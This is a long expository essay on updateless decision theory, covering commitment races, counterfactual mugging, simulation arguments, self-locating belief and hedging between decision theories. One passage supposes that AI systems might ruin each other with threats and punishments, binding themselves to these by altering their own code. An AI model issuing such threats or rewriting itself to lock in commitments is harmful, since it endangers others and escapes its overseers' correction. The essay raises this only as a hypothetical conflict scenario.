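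The general commitment covers so many problems that a mistake in it could be very harmful. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything then. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. Things would have gone badly if she could have bound herself to do it.

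An agent could leave herself room to revise the commitment, as Macé and colleagues suggest for hypotheses she hadn't thought of. But other people can then exploit her by giving her reasons to revise it. A commitment that she would drop whenever doing so benefited her would not help the hitchhiker.

### Racing to commit

The pressure to commit early is stronger when other agents are trying to do the same. Kokotajlo considers "consequentialists", agents who choose acts entirely for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. In his account, they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried about their reputations. So whichever of them commits first can largely control what the others do.

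In the game of Chicken, a driver can commit by throwing her steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. He then swerves, and with the earlier payoffs he gets −1 and she gets 0. If both throw out their wheels before noticing what the other has done, they crash and get −10 each.

Suppose this happens with probability s when both drivers race to commit. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first, and the slower driver notices in time to swerve. Racing has an expected value of −10s − ½(1 − s), while a driver who lets the other commit gets −1, so racing is better if s is below about 5%. At 4%, each driver can expect −0.88 by racing. They would average −0.5 if they agreed to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but waiting to agree is too risky for either driver if the other might already be committing.

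An agent can win a commitment race without committing earlier in time than her rival. Kokotajlo argues that each agent learns about the others as she thinks, and that an agent who learns of a commitment before making her own will adapt to it. If she works out that her rival will make a demand, she may give in before he has made it. She can therefore lose by thinking about him too carefully before she commits. Kokotajlo sees becoming updateless as a way to make many commitments at once, so agents who want to win these races have a strong incentive to become updateless before they have thought enough.

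Even well-meant commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to resisting and severely punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the share given by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

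To see how they could conflict, suppose that Ann and Ben have $180 to divide, that the rules allow Ben at most $90, and that they get nothing if they disagree.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The most each could get | $180 | $90 |
| Nash solution | $90 | $90 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | $120 | $60 |

If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, she insists on $120 and he insists on $90. Their demands add up to $210, $30 more than there is to divide. Each sees the other as a bully, and if both have bound themselves to punish bullies, they fight, which leaves both worse off than either solution would have.

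The great commitment doesn't specify which solution Ann and Ben should use. Ann would have benefited from committing first to whatever favoured her, and so would Ben. One of Schmied's readers asked whether he had just committed himself to always demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. If both players have committed to taking $9, neither gets anything.

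Kokotajlo argues that even rational agents who see the danger have an incentive to commit before thinking it through, because each gains by moving early, even though all would gain if everyone waited. He also thinks AI systems could ruin each other with threats even if people seldom do, partly because AI systems could bind themselves by altering their code, and partly because a threat might be so devastating that reputation would no longer restrain whoever made it. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

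*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitment, so that they could not influence what it committed to. Within days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw in this argument. The author now claims only that the proposed method might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments, such as the $30 overlap between Ann's and Ben's, from escalating into disaster.

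## Following them from uncertainty about where one is, or concern for other possible worlds

An agent who made no commitment before Omega scanned her may still have reason to pay him, because she may not know where she is. Omega has to find out what she would do on hearing that the coin landed tails. Suppose he does this by simulating her so closely that the simulation has the same thoughts. The simulated agent hears the same request and can't tell that she is simulated. So when Omega asks for $100, the agent can't be sure that she is the real one.

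Say that Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads, since only then does he need the answer. Let s be the agent's credence that she is the simulation. If she is, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. If she isn't, paying costs $100. The expected gain from paying is:

s × $10,000 − (1 − s) × $100

This is positive if s is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. If she is sure that Omega works this way, s is plausibly ½, because a fair coin decides whether the request goes to the simulation or to the real agent. Paying is then worth $4,950, the same as under the prior. Even a follower of CDT can accept this argument, since the simulated agent's answer causes Omega's payment.

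Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the idea to writings on Newcomb's problem from 2005 and 2006. A chooser who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box rather than both. Followers of FDT think of one choice as settling both the forecast and the act, whereas this chooser controls only one of the two and doesn't know which.

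### What the simulation argument assumes

Omega might base his prediction on a gene, or on statistics about similar people, without creating anyone who could wonder whether she is in a simulation. But the agent needn't be certain that he uses a simulation. If the probability that he does is q, the odds that she is simulated rather than real are q to 1, and she should pay if q × $10,000 is more than $100, which means q must be more than 1%.

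If the prize on heads were only $150, paying would still be the better policy in advance, with an expected value of $25, so a follower of UDT would pay. But someone who relies on the simulation argument would pay only if q were above two thirds.

The argument also changes the story slightly. Omega is supposed never to lie, but he tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. An agent who believes that he is honest even with simulations can infer that she is real, so she has no reason to pay.

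Finally, the simulated agent has to care about the real one. She won't receive the $10,000 herself, and she may stop existing once she answers. If she wants money only for whichever of the two she is, she gains nothing by paying if she is simulated and loses $100 if she is real, so she refuses.

The same assumption matters when two exact copies sit in separate rooms, and each can either keep $1,000 or send the other $1 million. Suppose each wants money only for herself. A follower of EDT sends the million, because her copy will almost certainly do the same. A follower of CDT keeps the $1,000, even if she is unsure which copy she is, because the million would go to someone else either way.

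### Halfers, thirders and the absent-minded driver

Philosophers disagree about how confident an agent should be that she is a simulation. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep and then toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, "halfers" think she should give heads a probability of ½, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" think she should give it ⅓, because only a third of the wakings she can expect follow heads.

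Cooper and colleagues show how this affects Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. They suppose that he tosses a coin. On heads, he decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, he simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulated chooser one-boxes. The chooser's credence that she is simulated is then ¼ by halfing and ⅓ by thirding. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff under both rules here, by $249,250 with halfing and about $332,667 with thirding.

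They disagree about the absent-minded driver, who gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for missing both. Suppose he has adopted the policy that is best in advance, which is to continue at each exit with probability ⅔. He then arrives at an exit and asks whether he should change his policy.

Thirding gives each exit a credence proportional to how often he can expect to be there. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so his credences are 3/5 and 2/5. If he follows CDT, he holds fixed what he would do at the other exit. Continuing past the first exit is then worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, which gives:

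Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to change his policy. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else can't do better by departing from it now. Continuing with probability ⅔ is the only ratifiable policy for this driver.

A halfer who follows CDT instead gives a probability of ⅓ to the journey on which he leaves at the first exit, and splits the remaining ⅔ evenly between the two exits he reaches on the longer journeys. His credences are therefore ⅔ for the first exit and ⅓ for the second, so continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting is worth 4/3. He wants to continue more often, and has no reason to change only when his probability of continuing is about 0.74.

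With EDT, the roles of halfing and thirding are reversed. A follower of EDT treats his choice of a probability c as evidence of what he does at both exits. If he uses halfing, he learns nothing from arriving at an exit about how the journey will go, so he maximizes 4c − 3c², as before. If he uses thirding, he gives double weight to journeys that reach the second exit, so he maximizes (8c − 6c²)/(1 + c). That is too much weight, because he already takes his choice to settle what happens at both exits.

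| Rule for self-locating belief | CDT: continues with probability | Value in advance | EDT: continues with probability | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

So an updateful driver can reach the updateless answer by pairing CDT with thirding or EDT with halfing. But the first pairing is less reliable. Suppose he comes to two identical junctions and gets $10 for turning left at both, $20 for turning right at both, and nothing otherwise. If he follows CDT and expects to turn left at the other junction, he should turn left at this one, so turning left at both is ratifiable. If he follows EDT with halfing, he should turn right.

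The driver also needs a way to randomise. If he can only exit every time or continue every time, neither policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding. When he expects always to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. When he expects always to leave, he must be at the first exit, and would do better to continue and take the second.

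UDT avoids the choice between halfing and thirding. In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalls that problems of self-location first led him to think in an updateless direction.

### When a follower of CDT can recover the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a follower of CDT can always recover the ex ante optimal policy by adopting suitable self-locating beliefs. In their setting, the agent's policy π₀ assigns a probability to each available action. The problem consists of a set of states, and a "dependant" acts in each one. A dependant may be the agent herself, a copy of her, a predictor, or anything else whose behaviour depends on her policy. A dependence function Fⱼ gives the policy of dependant j for each policy the agent might have.

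Once the policies are fixed, chance selects an action in the first state, independently of everything else. This action leads to another state, perhaps with further chance involved, and the process continues until the problem ends and the agent gets her payoff. As in UDT, the value of a policy in advance is the payoff she can expect *given* that she has it, whether or not she could have caused the dependants to behave as they do.

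In the simplest case, every dependant is an exact copy of the agent. The absent-minded driver is an example, because his two selves always share a policy. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that in such cases every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

Some things that depend on an agent do not copy her exactly. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each decide whether to cooperate with the other or testify against her. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does.

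In the first version, Theodora reasons much as her sister does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as one of seven people, six of them simulated. Thirding makes her 6/7 confident that she is a simulation.

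Her best policy in advance is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth 2.19. This policy is ratifiable under CDT, but so are two others. One is always to defect, which is worth 2.08. The other is to cooperate with probability about 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy she could have. Ratifiability depends only on whether a small move towards some action would increase the policy's value in advance, so a bad policy can be ratifiable too.

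The same thing happens in Bomb if the predictor always runs one simulation of the agent seeing a bomb in Left. An agent who expects to take Left should be almost certain that she is simulated, because real agents with this policy hardly ever see a bomb. Taking Left then saves the real agent $100. But if she expects to take Right, she is about as likely to be real as simulated, and taking Left has an even chance of killing her. Both policies are ratifiable, so CDT doesn't determine which she should follow.

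### Beliefs without simulations

We can redescribe a dependant as running a fixed number of simulations only if its dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. In the second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her act at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's chance of cooperating on both occasions equals this probability. She therefore cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial in p.

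For such cases, Cooper and colleagues propose a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It gives each dependant a weight, ρ, that is large enough to reflect how strongly its policy responds to small changes in the agent's. If N(s) is the number of times she can expect state s to occur, and ρ(s) is the weight of the dependant that acts there, her credence that she is in s is:

P(s) = ρ(s) × N(s) / Σ ρ(s′) × N(s′)

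The rule also translates what she does into what the dependant would do. Cooper and colleagues prove that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with these beliefs if the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning roughly that they have no jumps or sharp corners.

In the second version, cooperating with probability p has an expected value of 2.1 + 0.8p in advance, so Dorothea should always cooperate. With Cooper and colleagues' weights, her credence is 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, and Dorothea gains 3 if that happens. Her expected gain is 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

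Cooper and colleagues extend the result to agents who might make several different observations, by treating each observation separately. An agent who reasons this way in counterfactual mugging can assign probability ½ to being Omega's model of her, even if Omega runs no simulation, and she will pay. But she reaches the updateless answer by going back to even odds that the coin landed heads, as if Omega hadn't told her the result.

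She seems to have no reason to believe this unless she already wants to justify the policy. Dorothea knows that she isn't her sister. If the twins wore shoes of different colours, each could tell who she was by looking down, but Cooper and colleagues point out that ruling out the other twin can make the best policy unratifiable. The rule also ignores how the dependence arises. If a lesion were correlated with an agent's policy of smoking, it could count as a dependant, and she would have to give some credence to being the lesion.

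The rule also assumes something about preferences. When Dorothea considers the possibility that she is Theodora, she still cares only about Dorothea's prison sentence, though a self-interested Theodora would not.

### Problems that no such beliefs can solve

The results above require a dependant's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's. Cooper and colleagues prove that without this requirement, there is a problem whose only ex ante optimal policy is not ratifiable under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief.

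In this problem, an agent has a bottle of wine. Yesterday a predictor poisoned it if he foresaw any chance that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. If her policy is to drink with probability p, its expected value in advance is −100p, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose she expects to follow this policy. If she is a simulation in the predictor's mind, it doesn't matter what she does, because the real agent won't drink the wine. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe, and drinking it is worth 1. So if she gives any credence to being the real agent, she should drink, and the policy isn't ratifiable.

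The proof assumes that she gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and that she thinks choosing an act makes that copy more likely to perform it. It also assumes that she gives no credence to situations that can't occur under her policy. She would leave the wine alone if she thought there was more than about a 1% chance that it was poisoned, but she would have to think this while expecting to follow a policy that guarantees it isn't.

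Dropping these assumptions doesn't help much. Cooper and colleagues show that if a theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable in every problem, then in some problems it also makes every randomising policy ratifiable, however bad.

The results also require the agent and her dependants to randomise independently. Suppose she can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box her simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, he chose a box at random. With independent randomisation, choosing a box by tossing a coin is worth ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and this policy is ratifiable. If the real and simulated agents' coins always land the same way, she loses $1 whenever her policy has her take a box, so the best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding $3, so she should take one.

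Other researchers have since looked for ratifiable policies when the best policy is too hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies agents who forget, as the driver does. It proves that deciding whether some policy reaches a target value or all policies fall short by at least a small margin is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Optimization algorithms are better suited to finding policies that are ratifiable under CDT.

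Neal applies ratifiability to "Newcomb insurance", in which the chooser also bets on whether the prediction was right. If the predictor simulates her thoughts, taking one box and betting that he is right is worth close to 125. The other strategies are worth close to 75, 25 and −25 by EDT's calculation. The best strategy is also ratifiable under CDT, once she considers that her other self is almost certainly choosing it too.

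### Caring about other worlds

An agent can be certain that she is real and that the coin landed tails, and still care what happens in a world where it landed heads. She might believe that such a world exists. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, a toss that depends on a quantum event lands both ways, in different branches of the universe. Or she might think the other world is merely possible and still care what happens in it.

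Let k be the value she puts on a dollar for her counterpart in the heads world, compared with a dollar for herself. If she follows EDT and Omega never errs, her paying shows that her counterpart gets the money. Paying is then worth k × $10,000 − $100, so she should pay if k is above 1%. If Omega is right only 90% of the time, paying raises the probability that her counterpart gets the money by 80 percentage points, so she should pay if k is above 1.25%.

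She has updated on everything she knows, and she pays for the same sort of reason that someone might give $100 to a stranger. This reason isn't available to a follower of CDT, since nothing she does in this world causes anything in the other. The two theories respond to Omega as follows:

| The agent who hears that the coin landed tails | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Knows she is real and cares only about her own world | Refuse | Refuse |
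| Knows she is real and cares about the heads world too | Refuse | Pay |
| May be simulated and cares about the real agent | Pay | Pay |
| May be simulated and cares only about herself | Refuse | Refuse |

If a follower of EDT cares about every world in proportion to its prior probability, she will act much as UDT 1.0 recommends. We can then think of the prior as a measure of how much she cares about each world, rather than how likely she thinks it is. This would explain why observation doesn't change the prior, since finding out where she lives needn't make her care less about people elsewhere. It would also mean that two people with different priors might both be right, as two people with different tastes can be.

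Concern for other worlds even gives an agent some reason to take Left in Bomb. If the other worlds are real, then for every agent who sees the bomb and burns, about 10²⁴ counterparts end up with $100 more than they would otherwise have had, so she is sacrificing herself for them. If burning is as bad for her as losing $1 billion, she should take Left as long as she values their money at more than 10⁻¹⁷ times her own. But someone who cares deeply about her counterparts can still deny that any number of $100 gains outweighs an agonising death.

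She has this reason to pay only if she cares about the other worlds involved. She might care about other branches of a quantum toss but not about a world where a digit of pi is different, since no such world is possible. If she believes that only one world exists and doesn't care about merely possible ones, she has no reason to pay.

Selfish agents in different worlds might gain by trading, each looking after the other's interests in the expectation that the other will do the same, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But when an agent hands over $100 in the tails world, the counterpart in the heads world has no way to repay it, so a bargain would need other offers in which the agent in the heads world pays and the one in the tails world benefits.

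### Indexical preferences

Most people seem to care especially about themselves and the world they inhabit. Preferences that refer to oneself, here or now are called indexical. Dai has said that objections such as Bomb have some force when applied to humans, because humans seem to have indexical preferences and UDT assumes that agents don't. He adds that he made this assumption without fully intending to, and that it isn't clear how to remove it while keeping what is attractive about the theory.

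The assumption is in the utility function. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent considers several world-programs, P1, P2 and so on, and assigns utility to a list of histories, one for each program. She can value what happens in P1 more than what happens in P2, but her utility function can't express a preference for "whichever one I am in". Similarly, a follower of UDT can value one copy of herself more than another, but only if that preference doesn't change when she finds out which copy she is.

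Suppose someone will be copied tonight. One copy will wake in a green room and the other in a red room. The copy in the green room can either keep $10 or have the experimenters give the other copy $50. Before she is copied, she thinks she is equally likely to wake in either room. Giving is worth ½ × $50 = $25 to her and keeping is worth ½ × $10 = $5, so she wants whoever wakes in the green room to give.

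When she wakes and sees green walls, she learns nothing about what the world contains, because she already knew there would be one copy in each room. But if she wants money for herself, she now prefers the $10. A follower of UDT who values both copies equally gives the $50. One who had always cared only about the copy in the green room would keep the $10, and would have planned to do so the night before.

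Someone with indexical preferences might follow CDT. Dai finds this unsatisfactory, because if she could modify herself, she would have an incentive to give up both CDT and her indexical preferences. In the example, she would gain $20 in expectation by making herself care equally about both copies before she goes to sleep. He considers how to handle such preferences a large open problem. He isn't sure that they are justified, and thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in AI systems.

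UDT can apply even to people who don't care about other worlds. In counterfactual mugging, it can rank policies for an agent who wants only money in the actual world. She only has to be unsure, before the toss, which world is actual; she doesn't have to believe in the heads world or care about it. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, she can complain that the ranking no longer reflects what she wants.

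Copies raise a more basic problem, because UDT can't rank policies until someone specifies how much each copy's money counts. No fixed weighting captures the preference of a woman who wants the money to go to her, whichever copy she is. Decision theory is supposed to take an agent's wants as given, so if UDT can be applied to her choice only after replacing her wants with others, it isn't yet a standard of rational choice for her.

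A defender can correctly point out that, the night before, the agent would have welcomed having her preferences replaced. This gives her a good reason to change them before she goes to sleep. But if she wakes in the green room with her old preferences, changing them will cost her $10.

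## How far to follow the theory while doubting it

Someone who has weighed the arguments over UDT may find none decisive. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that UDT is the right standard, and divides the other 90% between CDT and EDT. When Omega tells her the coin landed tails and asks for $100, UDT recommends paying and the other two theories recommend refusing.

She could act on whichever theory she thinks most likely to be right, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Or she could hedge, by working out how good each act is according to each theory, multiplying by her credence in that theory and adding up the results. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, call this total the act's meta expected value. For someone torn between EDT and CDT, it is:

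MEV(A) = P(EDT) × EEV(A) + P(CDT) × CEV(A)

Here EEV(A) is the expected value of act A by EDT's formula, and CEV(A) is its expected value by CDT's.

### Reasons to hedge

Two variations on Newcomb's problem, both with a 99% reliable predictor, change only the contents of the transparent box.

| Other box | According to EDT | According to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| $980,000 | The choices are equally good | Taking both is better by $980,000 |
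| Nothing | Taking one is better by $980,000 | The choices are equally good |

An agent who is unsure which theory is right has nothing to lose by taking both boxes when the other box holds $980,000, or by taking only one when it is empty. Those seem clearly the right choices. But EDT doesn't require the first, and CDT doesn't require the second. If she ought to do only what the correct theory requires, we can't explain why she ought to choose this way in both cases.

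MacAskill and colleagues also imagine that a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves to everyone's satisfaction which decision theory is right. The agent is about to make a choice on which several lives depend, and she can read the book for $5. It would be reckless not to buy it, even though by CDT's standard buying the book and then taking both boxes is $5 worse than just taking both, and by EDT's standard buying it and then taking one box is $5 worse than just taking one.

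These examples suggest that she should pay some attention to theories she doubts, but they don't show that she should let a large loss according to one theory outweigh a small gain according to another. To support that further claim, MacAskill and colleagues appeal to how we react when the stakes change.

Suppose an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds a stick of gum. The opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if a predictor expected her to take it alone. It seems clear that she should leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box holds a million doses for certain, and the opaque box holds another million and the gum if the predictor expected her to take it alone. EDT still favours taking only the opaque box, but the expected gain is only the gum, while according to CDT she would give up a million lives. It now seems clear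 that she should take both. MacAskill and colleagues report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT.

The example with the guaranteed cure is weaker evidence for hedging than it looks. A commenter on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, an earlier LessWrong post by MacAskill, attributes our reaction to doubts about whether the predictor is perfect. The arithmetic supports this, since if the predictor is 99% reliable, taking both boxes saves 20,000 more lives on average even by EDT's calculation. The example with gum in the transparent box doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

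*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the same kind of weighting for uncertainty about norms in general and argues against My Favourite Theory.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues use hedging to argue that altruists should usually act on EDT. In their main example, one box holds one dose of a lifesaving cure, and a second holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves an average of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking only the second.

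If she has only 1% credence in EDT, hedging favours taking both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. It would favour taking only one box if EDT's stakes were more than 11.25 times as large.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that they are at least that large. The universe is probably very big, and many people in it will think about such problems much as she does. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they do too, and as an altruist she cares about the lives they save. Under CDT, these people make no difference to her decision, because she can't influence what they do.

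Suppose N other agents face the same problem, and her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. Each then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the difference according to EDT, so she should take one box if:

0.01 × (8.8 + 0.088N) > 0.99 × 1

This holds if N is above 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, and they consider their own figures conservative.

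Some agents might tend to choose the opposite of what she does. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if these agents exactly cancelled out those who tend to choose as she does. If they outnumbered the others, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes under EDT would still determine what she should do.

If the universe is infinite, infinitely many lives are saved whichever box her counterparts take, so adding up the lives gives the same total either way. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the expected value in larger and larger regions around her. But this method conflicts with the plausible principle that one world is better than another if it contains the same people, some are better off, and none are worse off.

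"The Evidentialist's Wager" says that the wager also supports FDT, because FDT, like EDT, can disagree with CDT by taking account of non-causal correlations between agents. The same is true of UDT. But the wager doesn't show that anyone should be updateless. A follower of EDT who cares only about her own winnings still refuses to pay Omega after tails.

An altruistic follower of EDT might pay Omega even if she doesn't follow UDT, much as someone who cares about other possible worlds would. In a large enough universe, other agents like her meet their own Omegas, and her paying is evidence that those whose coins land heads receive $10,000. Someone who cares mainly about her own money needs a separate calculation.

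### Hedging towards UDT

MacAskill and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their method suggests how it would go. By UDT's calculation, paying Omega is $4,950 better than refusing, and by CDT's and EDT's it is $100 worse. For someone with 10% credence in UDT, the difference in meta expected value is:

0.1 × $4,950 − 0.9 × $100 = $405

So she pays. More generally, let c be her credence in UDT, G the gain from following the policy according to UDT, and C the cost of following it now according to CDT and EDT. She follows the policy if cG > (1 − c)C, or equivalently if c > C/(C + G). For Omega's offer, this threshold is 100/5,050, or about 2%.

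The table applies this to earlier examples. The blackmailer demands $1 and threatens to do $100,000 of damage. I assume that she mistakenly threatens one in a million of the people who would refuse, and again that burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion.

| Situation | Gain according to UDT | Cost according to CDT and EDT | Credence in UDT needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | $979,010 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
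| Transparent boxes, million visible | $979,010 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $4,950 | $100 | 2% |
| Bomb with a $1,000 fine | $89 | $900 | 91% |
| Refusing the blackmailer | $0.90 | $99,999 | 99.999% |
| Bomb | Just under $100 | Just under $1 billion | 99.99999% |

Someone with 10% credence in UDT follows its policy only if G is more than nine times C. She pays the driver and Omega and leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box, as UDT recommends, but she departs from UDT by paying the blackmailer and by taking Right in Bomb.

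Many people would find this combination sensible, and may already be hedging. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, uses hedging to explain why people side with CDT in the smoking lesion problem but with EDT in the Psychopath Button. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to be rid of them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he doesn't want to die. Pressing the button wouldn't make him a psychopath, so CDT seems to recommend it, but most people think he shouldn't.

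If people do hedge, we can infer less from their reactions about which theory is correct. Someone who was 99.9% sure of UDT would still take Right in Bomb, so our horror at taking Left is weaker evidence against UDT than it seems. Likewise, someone with 1% credence in UDT would pay the driver, so our willingness to pay him is only weak evidence for it.

Hedging can also give her a reason to pay in cases where *Disentangling four motivations* argues that the other routes probably fail, even together. Suppose Omega uses the digit of pi, and she has known it from the start. If she gives 4% credence to a version of UDT whose prior leaves out the digit, paying scores 0.04 × $4,950 − 0.96 × $100 = $102. If Omega instead uses the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, she might give only 0.1% credence to a version whose prior leaves out that fact. Paying would then score about −$95, so she would refuse.

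However, hedging at the moment of choice doesn't make her an updateless agent. Suppose Omega's prize were $500 instead of $10,000. The policy of paying would be worth $200 in advance, but after tails, paying would score 0.1 × $200 − 0.9 × $100 = −$70. She would refuse, and Omega would have foreseen this. Yet before he scanned her, all three theories would have recommended committing to pay. Hedging is therefore dynamically inconsistent too, so she still has reason to commit in advance when she can.

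### Whether the theories share a scale

These sums assume that we can compare a gain according to one theory with a loss according to another. This is notoriously difficult for moral theories. If someone is unsure whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, it is hard to say how many deaths would be as bad as the wrong of killing.

MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT both start from what the agent wants and differ only in which probabilities they use, so she can apply the same utilities in both. They answer the objection that this unfairly favours EDT by describing an agent who is offered Newcomb's problem with money for charity, while her evil twin makes the same choice for half as much money and gives it to a cause that undoes the charity's work. She has $10,000 at stake according to CDT but only $4,800 according to EDT, so the method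 doesn't always make EDT's stakes larger.

UDT can also use the same utilities, but comparing the stakes is less straightforward. Suppose a doctor has just diagnosed a disease that one patient in 1,000 has, and treating it is worth 10. Under an updateful theory, treating this patient is better by 10. Under UDT, the policy of treating is better by only 0.01, because UDT weights the benefit by the prior probability of the diagnosis. She should treat the patient under both theories, but the stakes seem a thousand times smaller under UDT.

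We could correct for this by dividing UDT's figures by the prior probability of the observation. In counterfactual mugging, where tails has a probability of ½, this would double the gain to $9,900 and lower the threshold from 2% to 1%.

In Bomb, the probability of seeing the bomb is almost 1 if her policy is to take Right and 10⁻²⁴ if it is to take Left. If we correct the figures by dividing by 10⁻²⁴, UDT's gain of $100 becomes $10²⁶, and someone with 10% credence in UDT should take Left and burn. Leaving the figures uncorrected avoids this problem, but it needs some justification beyond the fact that UDT uses the same utilities.

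### Tiny credences and the choice of a rule

If she hedges, a theory she thinks almost certainly false can determine her decisions when the prize is large enough. If Omega offered $10 billion on heads, she should pay $100 as long as her credence in UDT was above about one in 50 million. The same is true of the wager. MacAskill and colleagues say that in an infinite universe, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for it to determine the choice, provided we compare worlds in the way they suggest.

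A critic of the wager tries to block this by giving some theories no credence. The post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer ...* uses the termite letter, where a homeowner who follows EDT pays $1,000 for nothing. A reader replied that this test might leave no decision theory with any credence unless we restricted it to fair problems. In his LessWrong post, MacAskill suggests instead that someone who limits how much any payoff can count, because she worries about tiny chances of enormous payoffs, should also do so when she hedges between theories.

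She may also doubt the rule for hedging. It has causal and evidential versions, and MacAskill thought there was probably an updateless one, though he hadn't worked it out. To choose between these versions, she needs a further rule, which she may also doubt, and so on without end.

Suppose she thinks hedging and following My Favourite Theory are equally likely to be right. She might weigh the $405 in favour of paying against the $100 in favour of refusing, and pay because ½ × $405 − ½ × $100 = $152.50. But this calculation is itself a kind of hedging, so a consistent follower of My Favourite Theory would reject it.

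In his post, MacAskill accepts that there is a regress but argues that it isn't vicious. He and his colleagues later call it a major challenge, and assume in their paper that it has a solution. They also find it unclear in what sense the agent *ought* to hedge, since the correct decision theory is supposed to determine what she rationally ought to do. They conclude only that if she ought to hedge, she should generally act on EDT.

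### Conforming to a policy without computing it

People rarely do such sums before they act, and they can follow a good policy without them. A hitchhiker who pays the driver because he keeps his word follows the best policy without comparing it to others.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, make a related point about decision theory in general. Many arguments for maximizing expected utility rest on the claim that people who don't will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one they can be certain is worse than another. According to Clifton and DiGiovanni, these arguments show only that someone who avoids such strategies *behaves as if* she had some prior and some utility function. She doesn't have to calculate with them, and the prior that fits her choices may be unrelated to what she believes.

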